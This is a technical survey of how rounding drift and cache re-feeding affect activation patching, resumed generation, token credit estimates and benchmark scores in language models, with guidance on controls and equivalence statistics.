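Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the Eiffel Tower activation carried enough information to change the city.

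When the overwriting activation comes from a stored file, the patch introduces both new content and drift. A control isolates the drift by putting the stored activation for the Colosseum prompt back at its own layer and position in a fresh run of the same prompt. The content is the same, so the output should hardly change.

Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is −6.00 in the fresh run, −5.97 with the prompt's own stored activation and +2.00 with the Eiffel Tower activation. The claimed effect is 8.00 and the control effect is 0.03, so drift of this size doesn't matter. If the claimed effect were 0.05, drift could explain much of it. Effects that small can't be measured on a single prompt with bf16 logits, because bf16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Averaging over many prompts and computing the logits in fp32 both help.

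Repeating the control with an activation taken from the fresh run tests the patching code. Zhou (2026) did this in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, which joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of a fine-tuned version. When Zhou patched a model's own activations back into it, the logits matched those of a normal run exactly in all retained records. Side effects of the patching code therefore can't explain the effects Zhou reports, many of which exceed 1 logit. Zhou also discarded the KV cache so the late layers computed their keys and values from the patched activations.

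If the fresh activation gives exactly zero and the stored one does not, the patching code works and the difference comes from the stored file. A weaker check is common in steering. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) set the steering strength to zero and confirmed that the logits matched the unmodified model's bit for bit. At zero strength the code returns the original activation unchanged, so the check rules out side effects of attaching the code but can't reveal an error in a stored vector.

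The control should be reported in logits. Many patching studies instead report a percentage of recovery:

recovery = (patched output − unpatched output) / (source output − unpatched output)

In the control, the source and the unpatched run have the same text, so the denominator is zero or only rounding error. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a scrambled version of the trigger. The outputs being compared were nearly identical, so tiny fluctuations produced enormous percentages. Measured in logits, the same control was flat at every layer.

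### Random errors of the same length

A patch can also change the output just by disturbing the model, regardless of the information it carries. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) measured this on school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of them when it reasoned step by step but only 8.7% when told to answer directly. The researchers patched single activations from the step-by-step runs into the last position of the direct-answer prompt. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of the many possible patches led to the right answer.

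They then took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each with a vector of the same length and a chosen cosine similarity to the original. The relative errors here follow from those cosines.

| Cosine with the original patch | Relative error | Patches that still gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 122% | 33.3% |
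| 0 | 141% | 20.7% |

About a fifth of the successful patches still worked with a completely random vector, so the patch's content can't explain those successes. At the other end of the table, an error of 71% spoiled fewer than one patch in five, which is reassuring about drift. If losses grew in proportion to the error, a 1% error would spoil about one patch in 400. But the study tested no errors between 0 and 71%, and each answer depends on up to 400 generated tokens. At any of these, the top candidates could be nearly tied, so that a small error changes the choice.

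The same idea can test whether drift acts like ordinary noise. The test adds random vectors, each as long as the drift at the patched position, to the fresh activation and compares their effects with that of the stored activation. Twenty draws, the number *FearCaut-Qwen* uses for each type of control, give a reasonable spread. If the stored activation moves the output far more than any of the random vectors, its error lies along a direction to which the model is sensitive, and a fault is a more likely cause than rounding.

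Vectors drawn evenly from all directions may make this benchmark too low, because rounding noise is larger where activations vary more. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations, which gives a vector that has no specific meaning but keeps the natural variation of the data. Such vectors match the drift more closely and, when scaled to its length, make a stricter control.

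### Why most small errors vanish

Errors much larger than rounding error often have little effect on a model's output. In July 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel proposed in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* that each real activation sits on a plateau, within which small changes barely affect the output, and that some directions are more sensitive than others.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped these plateaus, which they call stable regions. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". For each pair they moved the last token's activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 steps, and measured the change in the final layer. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped,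 then hardly changed again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed almost linearly instead, which the researchers take as a sign that both prompts lie in one region. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models had none.

Later work explains part of the mechanism. *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus a little more. Freezing the outputs of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus, while freezing attention made little difference. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) similarly reports that the cosine similarity between a model's activations with and without an injected vector climbed back towards 1 over the layers after the injection. An error introduced late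 has fewer layers in which to fade, so the same-activation control belongs at the same layer as the real patch.

Janiak and colleagues had noted Gemma as an exception, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in all six models they tested, including Gemma-2-9B. They also confirmed that two errors of equal length can have very different effects depending on their direction. In one of their measures, the least and most responsive directions differed by a factor of about 70. Directions that correspond to concepts, such as gender or wealth, changed the output slightly sooner than mixtures of two such directions did. By their formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive concept directions must go about 5% further than either direction alone to produce the same change. The reason plateaus exist is still unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that they may reflect general robustness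 rather than a mechanism that corrects errors.

Rounding drift is small on this scale. A relative error of 1% turns an activation by at most 0.6 degrees, whereas the same researchers turned activations by 20 to 30 degrees in examples where steering changed the subject of a story. However, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), the plateaus surround activations that the model produced but not random points with a similar distribution. A strongly steered or artificially constructed activation may therefore be more sensitive to drift and needs its own control.

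### What happens at a boundary

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to contradict the idea of stable regions, but the conflict is mostly one of scale. They changed the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B in fp32 by amounts near the limit of the format's precision. Most steps left the final activation unchanged, but a few caused sudden jumps, which they describe as chaotic. They divide each jump by the size of the step, so a jump of 0.0001 after a step of 10⁻¹¹ counts as an instability of ten million. The largest total movement they report in any final activation was about 0.015, so a region can be stable for practical purposes even if the last digits change abruptly.

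The roughness matters where two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues altered the input for "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens had almost equal logits, then tested a fine grid of further changes no larger than 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions. The top token differed between neighbouring grid points about 16% of the time, in a scattered pattern with hundreds of separate patches. Without the initial alteration, the top token for this prompt should have a clear lead.

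If a patching experiment records only the top token, drift that barely moves the logits can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. Measuring the logit difference avoids this, and the unpatched margin shows which prompts were near a tie to begin with. When an effect is very small, averaging over slightly perturbed runs can separate it from rounding error. Islam and colleagues estimated a model's sensitivity along one direction, where the true value was 615. A single run gave more than 900, while averages over 10 to 100 runs gave about 600.

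## Resuming generation from a saved state

Continuing a text from the middle requires much more of the model's earlier state than patching, which restores a single activation. Researchers usually rebuild that state by running the text through the model again. The rebuilt state differs slightly from the original, and in bf16 this difference often changes what the model writes next, although average scores mostly stay the same.

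### Why re-feeding gives a different cache

Re-feeding the tokens recomputes in one call the keys and values that the model had computed one at a time during decoding, so rounding can make the rebuilt cache slightly different from the original. The model uses the cache to compute every later token, so the difference persists for the rest of the generation.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a case in llama.cpp, a program for running models with compressed weights. On an RTX 4090 GPU, llama.cpp uses one kernel to multiply by these weights when a call contains up to eight tokens and another when it contains more. Both kernels first round the activations to 8 bits, so a tiny earlier difference can become a difference of one full rounding step.

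*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that generating from a saved cache should give the same text as recomputing the cache from scratch. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of the first tokens don't depend on what follows, and saving them to disk doesn't change them. The continuation therefore uses the same keys and values, and greedy decoding picks the same tokens. The argument is correct in exact arithmetic, but the deterministic kernels it assumes can still give different results when they process a different number of tokens at once. The paper acknowledges that rounding disturbs the logits slightly but calls the disturbance negligible, which may not be true when the top two tokens have close logits.

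### From a near-tie to a different text

Greedy decoding keeps choosing the same token as long as each logit changes by less than half the gap between the top two, according to *KVFocus* (2026). If the top two logits are 20.0 and 19.8, the second token can overtake the first only if at least one of those logits changes by 0.1 or more.

*Same Request, Different Answer* measures how often this happens in Qwen2.5-7B, with weights compressed to 4 bits, on 80 tasks that required calling software tools over several turns. The researchers ran each task once with the cache reused between requests and once with every prompt recomputed, then compared the tokens up to the first one that differed.

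| Gap between the top two logits | Tokens compared | Tokens that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Only 65 of 9,045 tokens (0.7%) changed, but each change occurred in a different task, so generation diverged in 65 of the 80 tasks.

The size of the accumulated error is a poor predictor of which texts will diverge. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compared TinyLlama's answers to 100 mathematics problems in bf16 and fp16, and 59 of the answers diverged. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers was no larger in these cases than in the others, but the gap between the top two logits was much smaller, with a median of about 0.00001 compared with 5.9. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens had exactly the same logit in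 bf16.

After the first changed token, the two runs continue from different text, and nothing forces them to converge again. Of the 59 diverged pairs, 24 ended at different lengths, in one case 236 tokens apart. An agent can diverge further, because a changed token may alter a tool call and so the information the agent receives next. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, reusing the cache with 16-bit weights changed the answers to 3.5% of single mathematics questions and 37.4% of the tool-use tasks, which chain about ten requests each.

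With 4-bit weights, the share of changed tasks rose to 82.5%. When the researchers converted those weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them on the 16-bit kernels, the share fell to 33.4%, so the compressed weights themselves were not the main reason for the rise.

The state that a server resumes from can also depend on earlier requests. By default, llama.cpp stores past conversations and searches them for one that begins the same way as the new request. Repeating an identical set of cached runs changed the results on 31 of 80 tasks with this store on, and on one task with it off. When the researchers restored the cache to a known state before each run, the cached runs and the recomputed runs each repeated exactly, but they still differed from each other.

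### Which token made the answer right?

Some research on reasoning models depends on restarting a text at one precise token. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a whole solution, and researchers would like to know which tokens were responsible for its success. One method cuts the solution at a token, substitutes the model's second choice, and lets the model finish several times from each version:

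credit = share of correct answers after the original token − share of correct answers after the alternative

Suppose each version has four continuations. If three answers are correct after the original and two after the alternative, the credit is 0.25. If one of the three correct answers becomes incorrect, the credit falls to 0.

In June 2026, Matteson measured how much re-feeding the text changes estimates of a token's credit. The tests used three models running in bf16 under vLLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem. Matteson then picked tokens at which the top two candidates had log-probabilities less than 1 apart, and estimated each token's credit in three passes with the same random seeds. Two passes resumed from the live cache, and one re-fed the text.

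The table shows how often a token's credit changed between positive, negative and zero from the first pass to the later ones, among tokens with non-zero credit in at least one pass. The last two columns, discussed below, show how consistently the same tokens were critical across passes.

| Model and continuations per version | Changed by re-feeding | Changed by repeating | Excess (points) | Overlap, re-fed | Overlap, repeated |
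|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 18.7 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 25.3 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 13.8 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 greedy | 40.2% | 13.8% | 26.5 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 26.3 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 27.8 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4, batch-invariant | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

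Re-feeding changed the estimate 14 to 28 percentage points more often than a plain repeat did. The choice of tokens exaggerates this difference somewhat, because a token whose credit was non-zero only after re-feeding automatically counts as a disagreement. If we count only tokens with non-zero credit in the first pass, the difference is 7 to 21 points, still well beyond chance in every configuration.

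Most of the changes were small. Typically an estimate moved to zero or away from it, and only 0.5 to 6.2% changed sign, compared with up to 5.9% in the repeated pass. The changes also nearly cancelled out, so re-feeding would barely affect an average over many tokens. In the main configuration, it shifted the average credit by −0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006).

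The choice of critical tokens was much less stable. Several published methods select tokens whose credit exceeds a threshold, then train on them or study them. Matteson imitated this with a threshold of 0.5 in either direction and computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets selected in different passes. The overlap between resumed and re-fed passes was 0.34 to 0.90. Between two resumed passes it was 0.63 to 0.96, which is the most that any method could be expected to reach under these conditions. For Phi-4-mini, if each pass selected 100 tokens, the resumed and re-fed passes would share only about 51, and two resumed passes about 77.

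Whenever the two estimates disagreed about selection, at least one was no further from the threshold than a single changed answer would move it. The finer estimates from using 16 continuations instead of 4 therefore raised the overlap from 0.68 to 0.90, although that test covered only ten problems.

Even the two resumed passes disagreed on 9 to 23% of the estimates, despite using the same seeds and requests. The first pass had added its continuations to the cache, so the second could reuse slightly more, which changed how the server grouped its work. A credit estimate from a single pass at such a token is unreliable however the researcher restarts the model.

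The perfect agreement under batch-invariant kernels was measured on only 395 tokens from one model and ten problems, and the kernels may not work as well in other settings. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) turned on vLLM's batch-invariant mode for Qwen2.5-14B and ran ten prompts alone and in pairs. Only seven of the prompts gave the same text both times.

Matteson's design can't separate the effect of recomputing the cache from the effect of the different batching that re-feeding causes. This hardly matters to someone who re-feeds texts, since both happen together. Matteson also didn't run a second re-fed pass, so we don't know how much results vary from one re-fed pass to another. Matteson develops a tool for saving model sessions and so has an interest in showing that re-feeding falls short, but the experiments didn't use the tool, and the paper's first recommendation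 is to use other people's batch-invariant kernels.

### Restarting at a stage of reasoning

Lorup studied restarts at a later point in the reasoning, with greedy decoding and much longer continuations. The tested model, a 14-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen2.5, writes three separate lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. On 200 GPQA questions, Lorup stopped the model just as merging began and continued each text both from the live cache and from a cache rebuilt by re-feeding the same tokens in one call. Lorup also ran an exact duplicate of each version, and the duplicates always agreed, so the replica floor was zero.

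| Result of re-feeding, out of 200 | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that changed | 166 | 0 |
| Final answers that changed | 49 | 0 |
| Answers that changed between right and wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Correct answers, live or equivalent cache | 93 | 92 |
| Correct answers, re-fed | 95 | 92 |

Accuracy in bf16 rose by one percentage point because nine questions were right only with the live cache and eleven only after re-feeding.

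The first token after the restart never changed, so a test that compares only the next token would have passed in all 200 cases. The first changed token came a median of 88 tokens after the restart. The typical relative error between the two caches was 1.2%, about what bf16 rounding produces.

When Lorup let the model write its own reasoning in bf16 and in fp32, only one of the 200 texts was the same in both, so any difference between the formats might have come from the text. Lorup therefore gave the model the same tokens in both formats, using the 200 texts written in bf16. The bf16 changes recurred, and fp32 still produced none, although the two fp32 caches differed by about 0.0004%. Zero changes in 200 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

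For this second comparison, Lorup rebuilt the "live" cache by feeding in the saved tokens one at a time, as in decoding. In all 12 checks on new texts, the result matched the real live cache bit for bit. Saved tokens can therefore be enough to recover the exact state, at least on the same machine and software, if the model processes them in the same pieces as before.

When Lorup then replaced the live version's cache with the re-fed one at all 48 layers, the model produced the re-fed version's text. The reverse swap produced the live version's text. Both swaps worked in all 24 diverging cases tested. In a later version of the model, with texts chosen without regard to whether they would diverge, both worked in all 43 cases that diverged. In the 13 cases where the two versions had agreed from the start, swapping changed nothing.

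At each step, a decoder's output depends on the new token, its position, the attention mask, and the cache. Lorup held all of these fixed except the cache, so little else could have changed the text, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. The swap rules out a hidden mistake, such as a wrong position in one of the versions, but it doesn't identify which layer or operation first introduced the difference.

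Lorup began this audit because of an earlier analysis of why training the system on its own output had failed to improve it. That analysis re-fed lines of reasoning that had succeeded before, and from the results Lorup inferred that the merging stage was the obstacle. The re-fed states then failed the comparison with live ones. The numerical difference was about 1%, but it meant that the measured success rate no longer described the system as it really ran, so Lorup withdrew the claim about how the model reasons. The merging stage may still be the obstacle, since the audit removed the evidence without testing the claim itself.

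### Does the cache make answers more accurate?

Chodavarapu and Xu reached a different conclusion in April 2026. They compared normal cached generation with generation without a cache, which recomputes the whole text at every step. They ran three models in fp16 on 700 GSM8K problems, using greedy decoding, top-k sampling and top-p sampling. The two versions produced different texts in all 31,500 pairs of runs, and the cached version was more accurate in eight of nine conditions.

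| Accuracy with cache / without cache | Greedy | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.3% / 2.0% | 3.3% / 1.2% | 2.8% / 1.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% / 2.0% | 6.5% / 1.7% | 5.0% / 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.9% / 2.1% | 3.9% / 1.1% | 3.3% / 1.3% |

They conclude that the cache biases the model in a consistent direction. If so, averaged results would be biased too. There are several reasons to doubt that rounding produced this gap.

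All the scores are extremely low, partly because the researchers stopped every answer after 128 tokens. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-8B scored 4.85% on GSM8K with a 128-token limit, which cut off 99.1% of its answers, and 93.18% with a 1,024-token limit. Under a tight limit, the version that writes shorter solutions scores higher even if its reasoning is no better. Chodavarapu and Xu accept that the scores don't measure reasoning ability, but they still treat the gap as a sign of bias.

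They also ran every problem with five random seeds. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, and they had made the software deterministic, so the 3,500 greedy pairs for each model should be 700 distinct pairs counted five times. The repetition makes the gaps look more certain than they are. Without it, the greedy gap for LLaMA-2 is about 23 correct answers against 14, which could be chance. For Mistral it is about 46 against 14, which is too large to be chance, so something favoured the cached version.

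Rounding may not explain the 100% rate of change within 128 tokens. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, reusing the cache in fp16 changed only 3.5% of GSM8K answers. Lorup's continuations changed in 83% of cases, even though they were often longer and used bf16, a coarser format. It would be odd for rounding in a finer format to produce a higher rate.

The internal measurements are also inconsistent with each other. Chodavarapu and Xu report that the two versions had identical activations after processing the prompt, yet the first differing token had a median position of one, the start of the generated text. Greedy decoding always chooses the same token from identical states. At the next step, the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations at the lowest layer measured was 0.49 in LLaMA-2 and 0.015 in Mistral. These values are far too low to be caused by rounding but are normal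 for two runs processing different tokens. An offset between the two generation programs could cause all of these results, but nobody has tested this.

Their strongest evidence for rounding is a separate test with 600 problems per model, in which fp32 removed every token change. A programming mistake would normally still cause changes in fp32. But the fp16 differences in this test were also far smaller than in the main experiment. The average KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was about 0.11, compared with more than 10 in the main experiment, and the reported rate of token changes was about 1%. The test therefore supports rounding as the cause of a small effect, but it does not explain the universal divergence or the accuracy gap.

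Lorup's result alone can't settle the disagreement. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy from re-feeding runs from −3.5 to +5.5 points, wide enough to include most of the gaps that Chodavarapu and Xu report. Two larger comparisons narrow the range. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports accuracy of 89 to 93%, with 20 of 1,300 results changing between right and wrong. The cache gave the right answer in 13 of those and the wrong one in 7. Its net gain was 0.46 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 1.15, which excludes all but the smallest of Chodavarapu and Xu's eight gaps. Verma ran 1,000 GSM8K questions through each of three models with and without reuse of cached prompts. Between 34 and 47% of the texts changed, but average accuracy moved by only −0.10, 0.00 and +0.90 points, with changes in both directions.

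Together, these studies make a general bias unlikely, but they used other models and other ways of reusing the cache, so they can't exclude a bias in Chodavarapu and Xu's setup.

Scoring can also create false changes. The first scoring program in *Same Request, Different Answer* accepted only one answer format and rejected 13 to 37% of the recomputed responses for their format alone. This inflated the number of apparent changes about fourfold. The researchers corrected the error by rescoring the saved texts.

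### How far a benchmark score can move

Yuan and colleagues ran each model with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and report that accuracy varied by up to 9%. This is the best-known figure for the effect of rounding on accuracy, but they didn't compare a live cache with re-feeding.

The 9% is the standard deviation of one reasoning model's scores, not the gap between its best and worst. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was tested on AIME'24, a competition mathematics test with 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the exact figure, 9.15 points, is equivalent to fewer than three problems. In fp32, the score was the same in all 12 runs. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's bf16 score varied by only 1.04 points.

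Even on AIME'24, the figure is extreme. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of a 30-problem score would be 9.1 points, and a real model should vary less because it reliably gets some problems right and others wrong. Much of the variation came from one hardware setup, four L40S GPUs, where the standard deviation across batch sizes was 13.5 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.8 points on the other three setups. Two models without special reasoning training varied by less than 2 points.

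The number of questions matters because opposite changes cancel, as they do for probe verdicts. If a share c of n answers changes between right and wrong, and both directions are equally likely, the typical change in accuracy between two runs is

√(c / n)

In Lorup's experiment, c was 10% and n was 200, which gives a typical change of 2.2 points in the score. With the same c, a 30-question score would typically change by 5.8 points and a 500-question score by 1.4.

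Averaging over repeated attempts also reduces the variation in scores. Yuan and colleagues had the same reasoning model solve the AIME'24 problems with random sampling under six hardware and batch settings. In bf16, the average score varied by 1.7 points between settings with 16 attempts per problem and by 0.37 points with 64. In fp32, it varied by 0.74 points with 64 attempts, so the higher precision no longer offered a visible advantage.

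Rounding affected the length of the answers more than their accuracy. Across the 12 greedy runs in bf16, this model's answer length for a given AIME'24 problem varied by about 9,200 tokens on average. A change of hardware could therefore look like an improvement in a study of methods for shortening a model's reasoning.

### Averages, selections and single cases

An average stays accurate only if the errors have no preferred direction. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which restarts software-writing agents from intermediate points, tested this by replacing some of the replayed outputs. The effects were consistent with roughly symmetric noise that mainly adds variance, but the paper warns that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift.

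Selecting cases by outcome can turn symmetric errors into a consistent shift. In Lorup's counts, the system answered 93 of 200 questions correctly from the live cache. After re-feeding, nine of those answers became wrong and eleven wrong answers became right, which raised the total to 95. A researcher who re-fed only the 93 successful cases would miss the eleven gains and see accuracy fall from 100% to 90%. They might conclude that some later stage of reasoning often fails.

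The same thing happens to tokens chosen for their high credit. Some passed the threshold because error raised their estimates, so reusing those estimates to measure the tokens overstates their average credit. Estimating the credit again with new continuations removes this bias, but it doesn't make the original selection more reproducible.

When a claim rests on a single text, errors can't average out across examples. If a model gives the right answer in the original run and a wrong one after a researcher changes a token and re-feeds the text, either the new token or the re-feeding may be responsible. Re-feeding the unchanged text several times, with different seeds if the model samples its words, shows how often the answer changes anyway. For studies that replay an agent's decisions, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) forbids reporting any effect smaller than the disagreement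 measured when a run is replayed with nothing changed.

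## Deciding whether the difference is consequential

The same drift can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another drawn from the same data. In Matteson's study, re-feeding barely changed the tokens' average credit but changed which tokens counted as critical. Deciding whether drift matters therefore starts with identifying the exact claim that relies on the stored activations and the result that would force its author to withdraw it.

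### Choosing the endpoint and the margin in advance

| Conclusion | What would overturn it | What to compare between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| An average, such as a probe's accuracy | A net shift in one direction | The net change and its interval |
| A ranking of two methods | A net change as large as the gap between them | The gap in each run, on the same examples |
| A selection, such as the most critical tokens | Different members | The overlap between the two selections |
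| A single case, such as one flagged transcript | A different verdict on that case | Its margin, and its verdict over repeated runs |
| A causal claim, such as the effect of a patch | A similar effect from drift alone | The claimed effect and the effect of restoring the stored activation to its own place |

Small changes in scores can reverse a ranking. Singh compared two methods of compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits on 1,000 mathematics problems, and their average scores were 74.28% and 73.70%. A net change of six answers would reverse that order, and on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. In five of eight such comparisons, the order of the methods reversed when Singh changed only the random sample of text used to calibrate the compression.

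The endpoint, the quantity used to judge whether the difference matters, includes the scoring rule. Singh raised one unmodified model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% just by changing how the scoring program extracted the final answer from the same output. Researchers should fix the texts, the scoring program and the probe's threshold before comparing the runs.

The equivalence margin, the largest change that would still leave the conclusion standing, should also be stated in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had done this. Without stated margins, Singh's own analysis went wrong when it used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin. This raised the number of claims with too few test questions from one to five. Singh later withdrew this reading because a measured result is not a margin, and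 the count went back to one.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data make that implausible. If they don't, the difference may be negligible, or the sample may be too small or noisy to reveal it. In an example from *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), comparing heart rates in two small groups gives a p-value of 0.28. The data don't establish a difference, but they also don't rule out one larger than 3 beats per minute, the largest difference considered unimportant in the example.

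Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by assuming a large difference and trying to reject it. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined this method for deciding whether two formulations of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. With a margin of m, it has three steps:

1. Assume that the true difference is +m or more, and test whether the data contradict this.
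2. Assume that it is −m or less, and test that too.
3. Conclude that the two are equivalent only if both tests reject their assumption, usually at the 5% level.

This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The figure is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses one end of the interval, and each end leaves out 5%.

Schuirmann compared the two one-sided tests with the usual practice of the time, which accepted a non-significant difference as equivalence if the study seemed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. For example, a small study with 10 degrees of freedom might measure a difference of 10 units against a margin of 20. The old practice accepted equivalence if the standard error was 6 but did not accept it if the standard error was 2, even though the second result is more precise. The two one-sided tests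 lead to the opposite conclusions, because the upper end of the 90% interval is 10 + 1.81 × 6 = 20.9 in the first case, just outside the margin, and 13.6 in the second.

A result can also differ significantly from zero and still be equivalent. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) distinguishes four outcomes, all of which occur in data on language models. The first three rows below come from *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama models on more than 20,000 questions. The last comes from the 200 questions in Lorup's re-feeding experiment. The 1-point margin is illustrative, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors and counts.

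| Change | Accuracy change in points (90% interval) | Different from zero? | Within ±1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command run again, 8B model | 0.0 (−0.1 to +0.1) | Not shown | Yes |
| 8-bit cache and attention, 70B model | −0.3 (−0.5 to −0.1) | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit weights, 8B model | −1.7 (−2.1 to −1.4) | Yes | No |
| Re-feeding instead of the live cache | +1.0 (−2.7 to +4.7) | Not shown | Not shown |

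The result of an ordinary test would be "no significant difference" for both the first row and the last, although only the first is evidence of sameness. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, has cases like the second row, which it calls "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". Four models scored differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the study's 10-point margin.

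The sample size needed depends on how many answers change between right and wrong. If that share is c and the true net change is zero, an 80% chance of passing both tests at the 5% level requires about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × c / m² ≈ 8.6 × c / m²

examples. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% of Khatri's probe verdicts changed, so showing that accuracy stays within 1 point would take about 2,400 texts, more than Khatri's two test sets contain together. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement.

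This formula follows Lakens. An estimate can miss the margin on either side, so the 20% risk of failure has to be split between the two, which gives the value 1.282. Singh's published tables use 0.842 instead, so their sample sizes are about 28% too small and the chance of passing is about 60% rather than the stated 80%.

### Statistics for changed labels

When the endpoint is a label, the two runs give a pair of labels for each text. McNemar's test checks whether the changes favour one direction and ignores the texts on which the runs agree. If L labels change from right to wrong and G from wrong to right, the statistic is

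(L − G)² / (L + G)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Lorup's 9 losses and 11 gains give 4/20 = 0.2, far below that. Without known correct answers, the same test can compare changes from negative to positive with changes from positive to negative.

With only a few changes, this approximation is unreliable, and an exact version treats each change as the toss of a fair coin. Even if every change goes the same way, the exact two-sided test needs at least six changes to reach the 5% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed result, and which needs at least five. A McNemar test on three changed labels cannot reach the 5% level, so a non-significant result is no evidence of sameness.

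Kübler and colleagues argue that only the direction of the changes can show that a model has got worse. Repeating the same command changed the correctness of 1.31% of answers, and harmless changes of hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. Two 8-bit versions of the 8B model had almost the same rate of such changes, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second lost accuracy, by 0.79 points. They hold that there is no principled rate of changed answers to expect from a sound model, so an observed rate cannot be tested against one.

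This argument is good if the conclusion is about accuracy. If the conclusion is about a selection or a single case, a changed label matters even if another change cancels it. The 1.31% from the repeated command is a replica floor, which also supplies much of the missing benchmark.

Cohen's kappa measures how well two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

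Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Khatri reports a kappa of 0.999 at the prompt and 0.941 at the 20th token. Kappa is most useful when one label is rare. Suppose 3 of 500 labels change, so the runs agree on 99.4% of texts. If about half the labels are positive, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.99. If the probe flags only 10 texts in one run and 11 in the other, chance agreement is 95.9% and kappa falls to 0.85, because the changes affect a large part of what the probe flagged.

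Neither statistic gives an upper limit on how often labels change. The Wilson interval does. For an observed share p among n texts, its upper limit is

[p + z²/2n + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when no label changes, as if a handful of texts could prove that none ever would. With no changes, Wilson's upper limit is about 3.84/(n + 3.84), which shrinks only as the sample grows.

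### Many probes on the same texts

These formulas assume independent trials, but the results of ten probes run on one text are not independent. A text close to the boundary of one probe is probably close to the boundaries of similar probes. Suppose the labels of 3 texts in 500 change for each of ten nearly identical probes. Pooling the results gives 30 changes in 5,000 labels and lowers the upper limit from 1.75% to 0.86%, although the researcher has learned almost nothing new.

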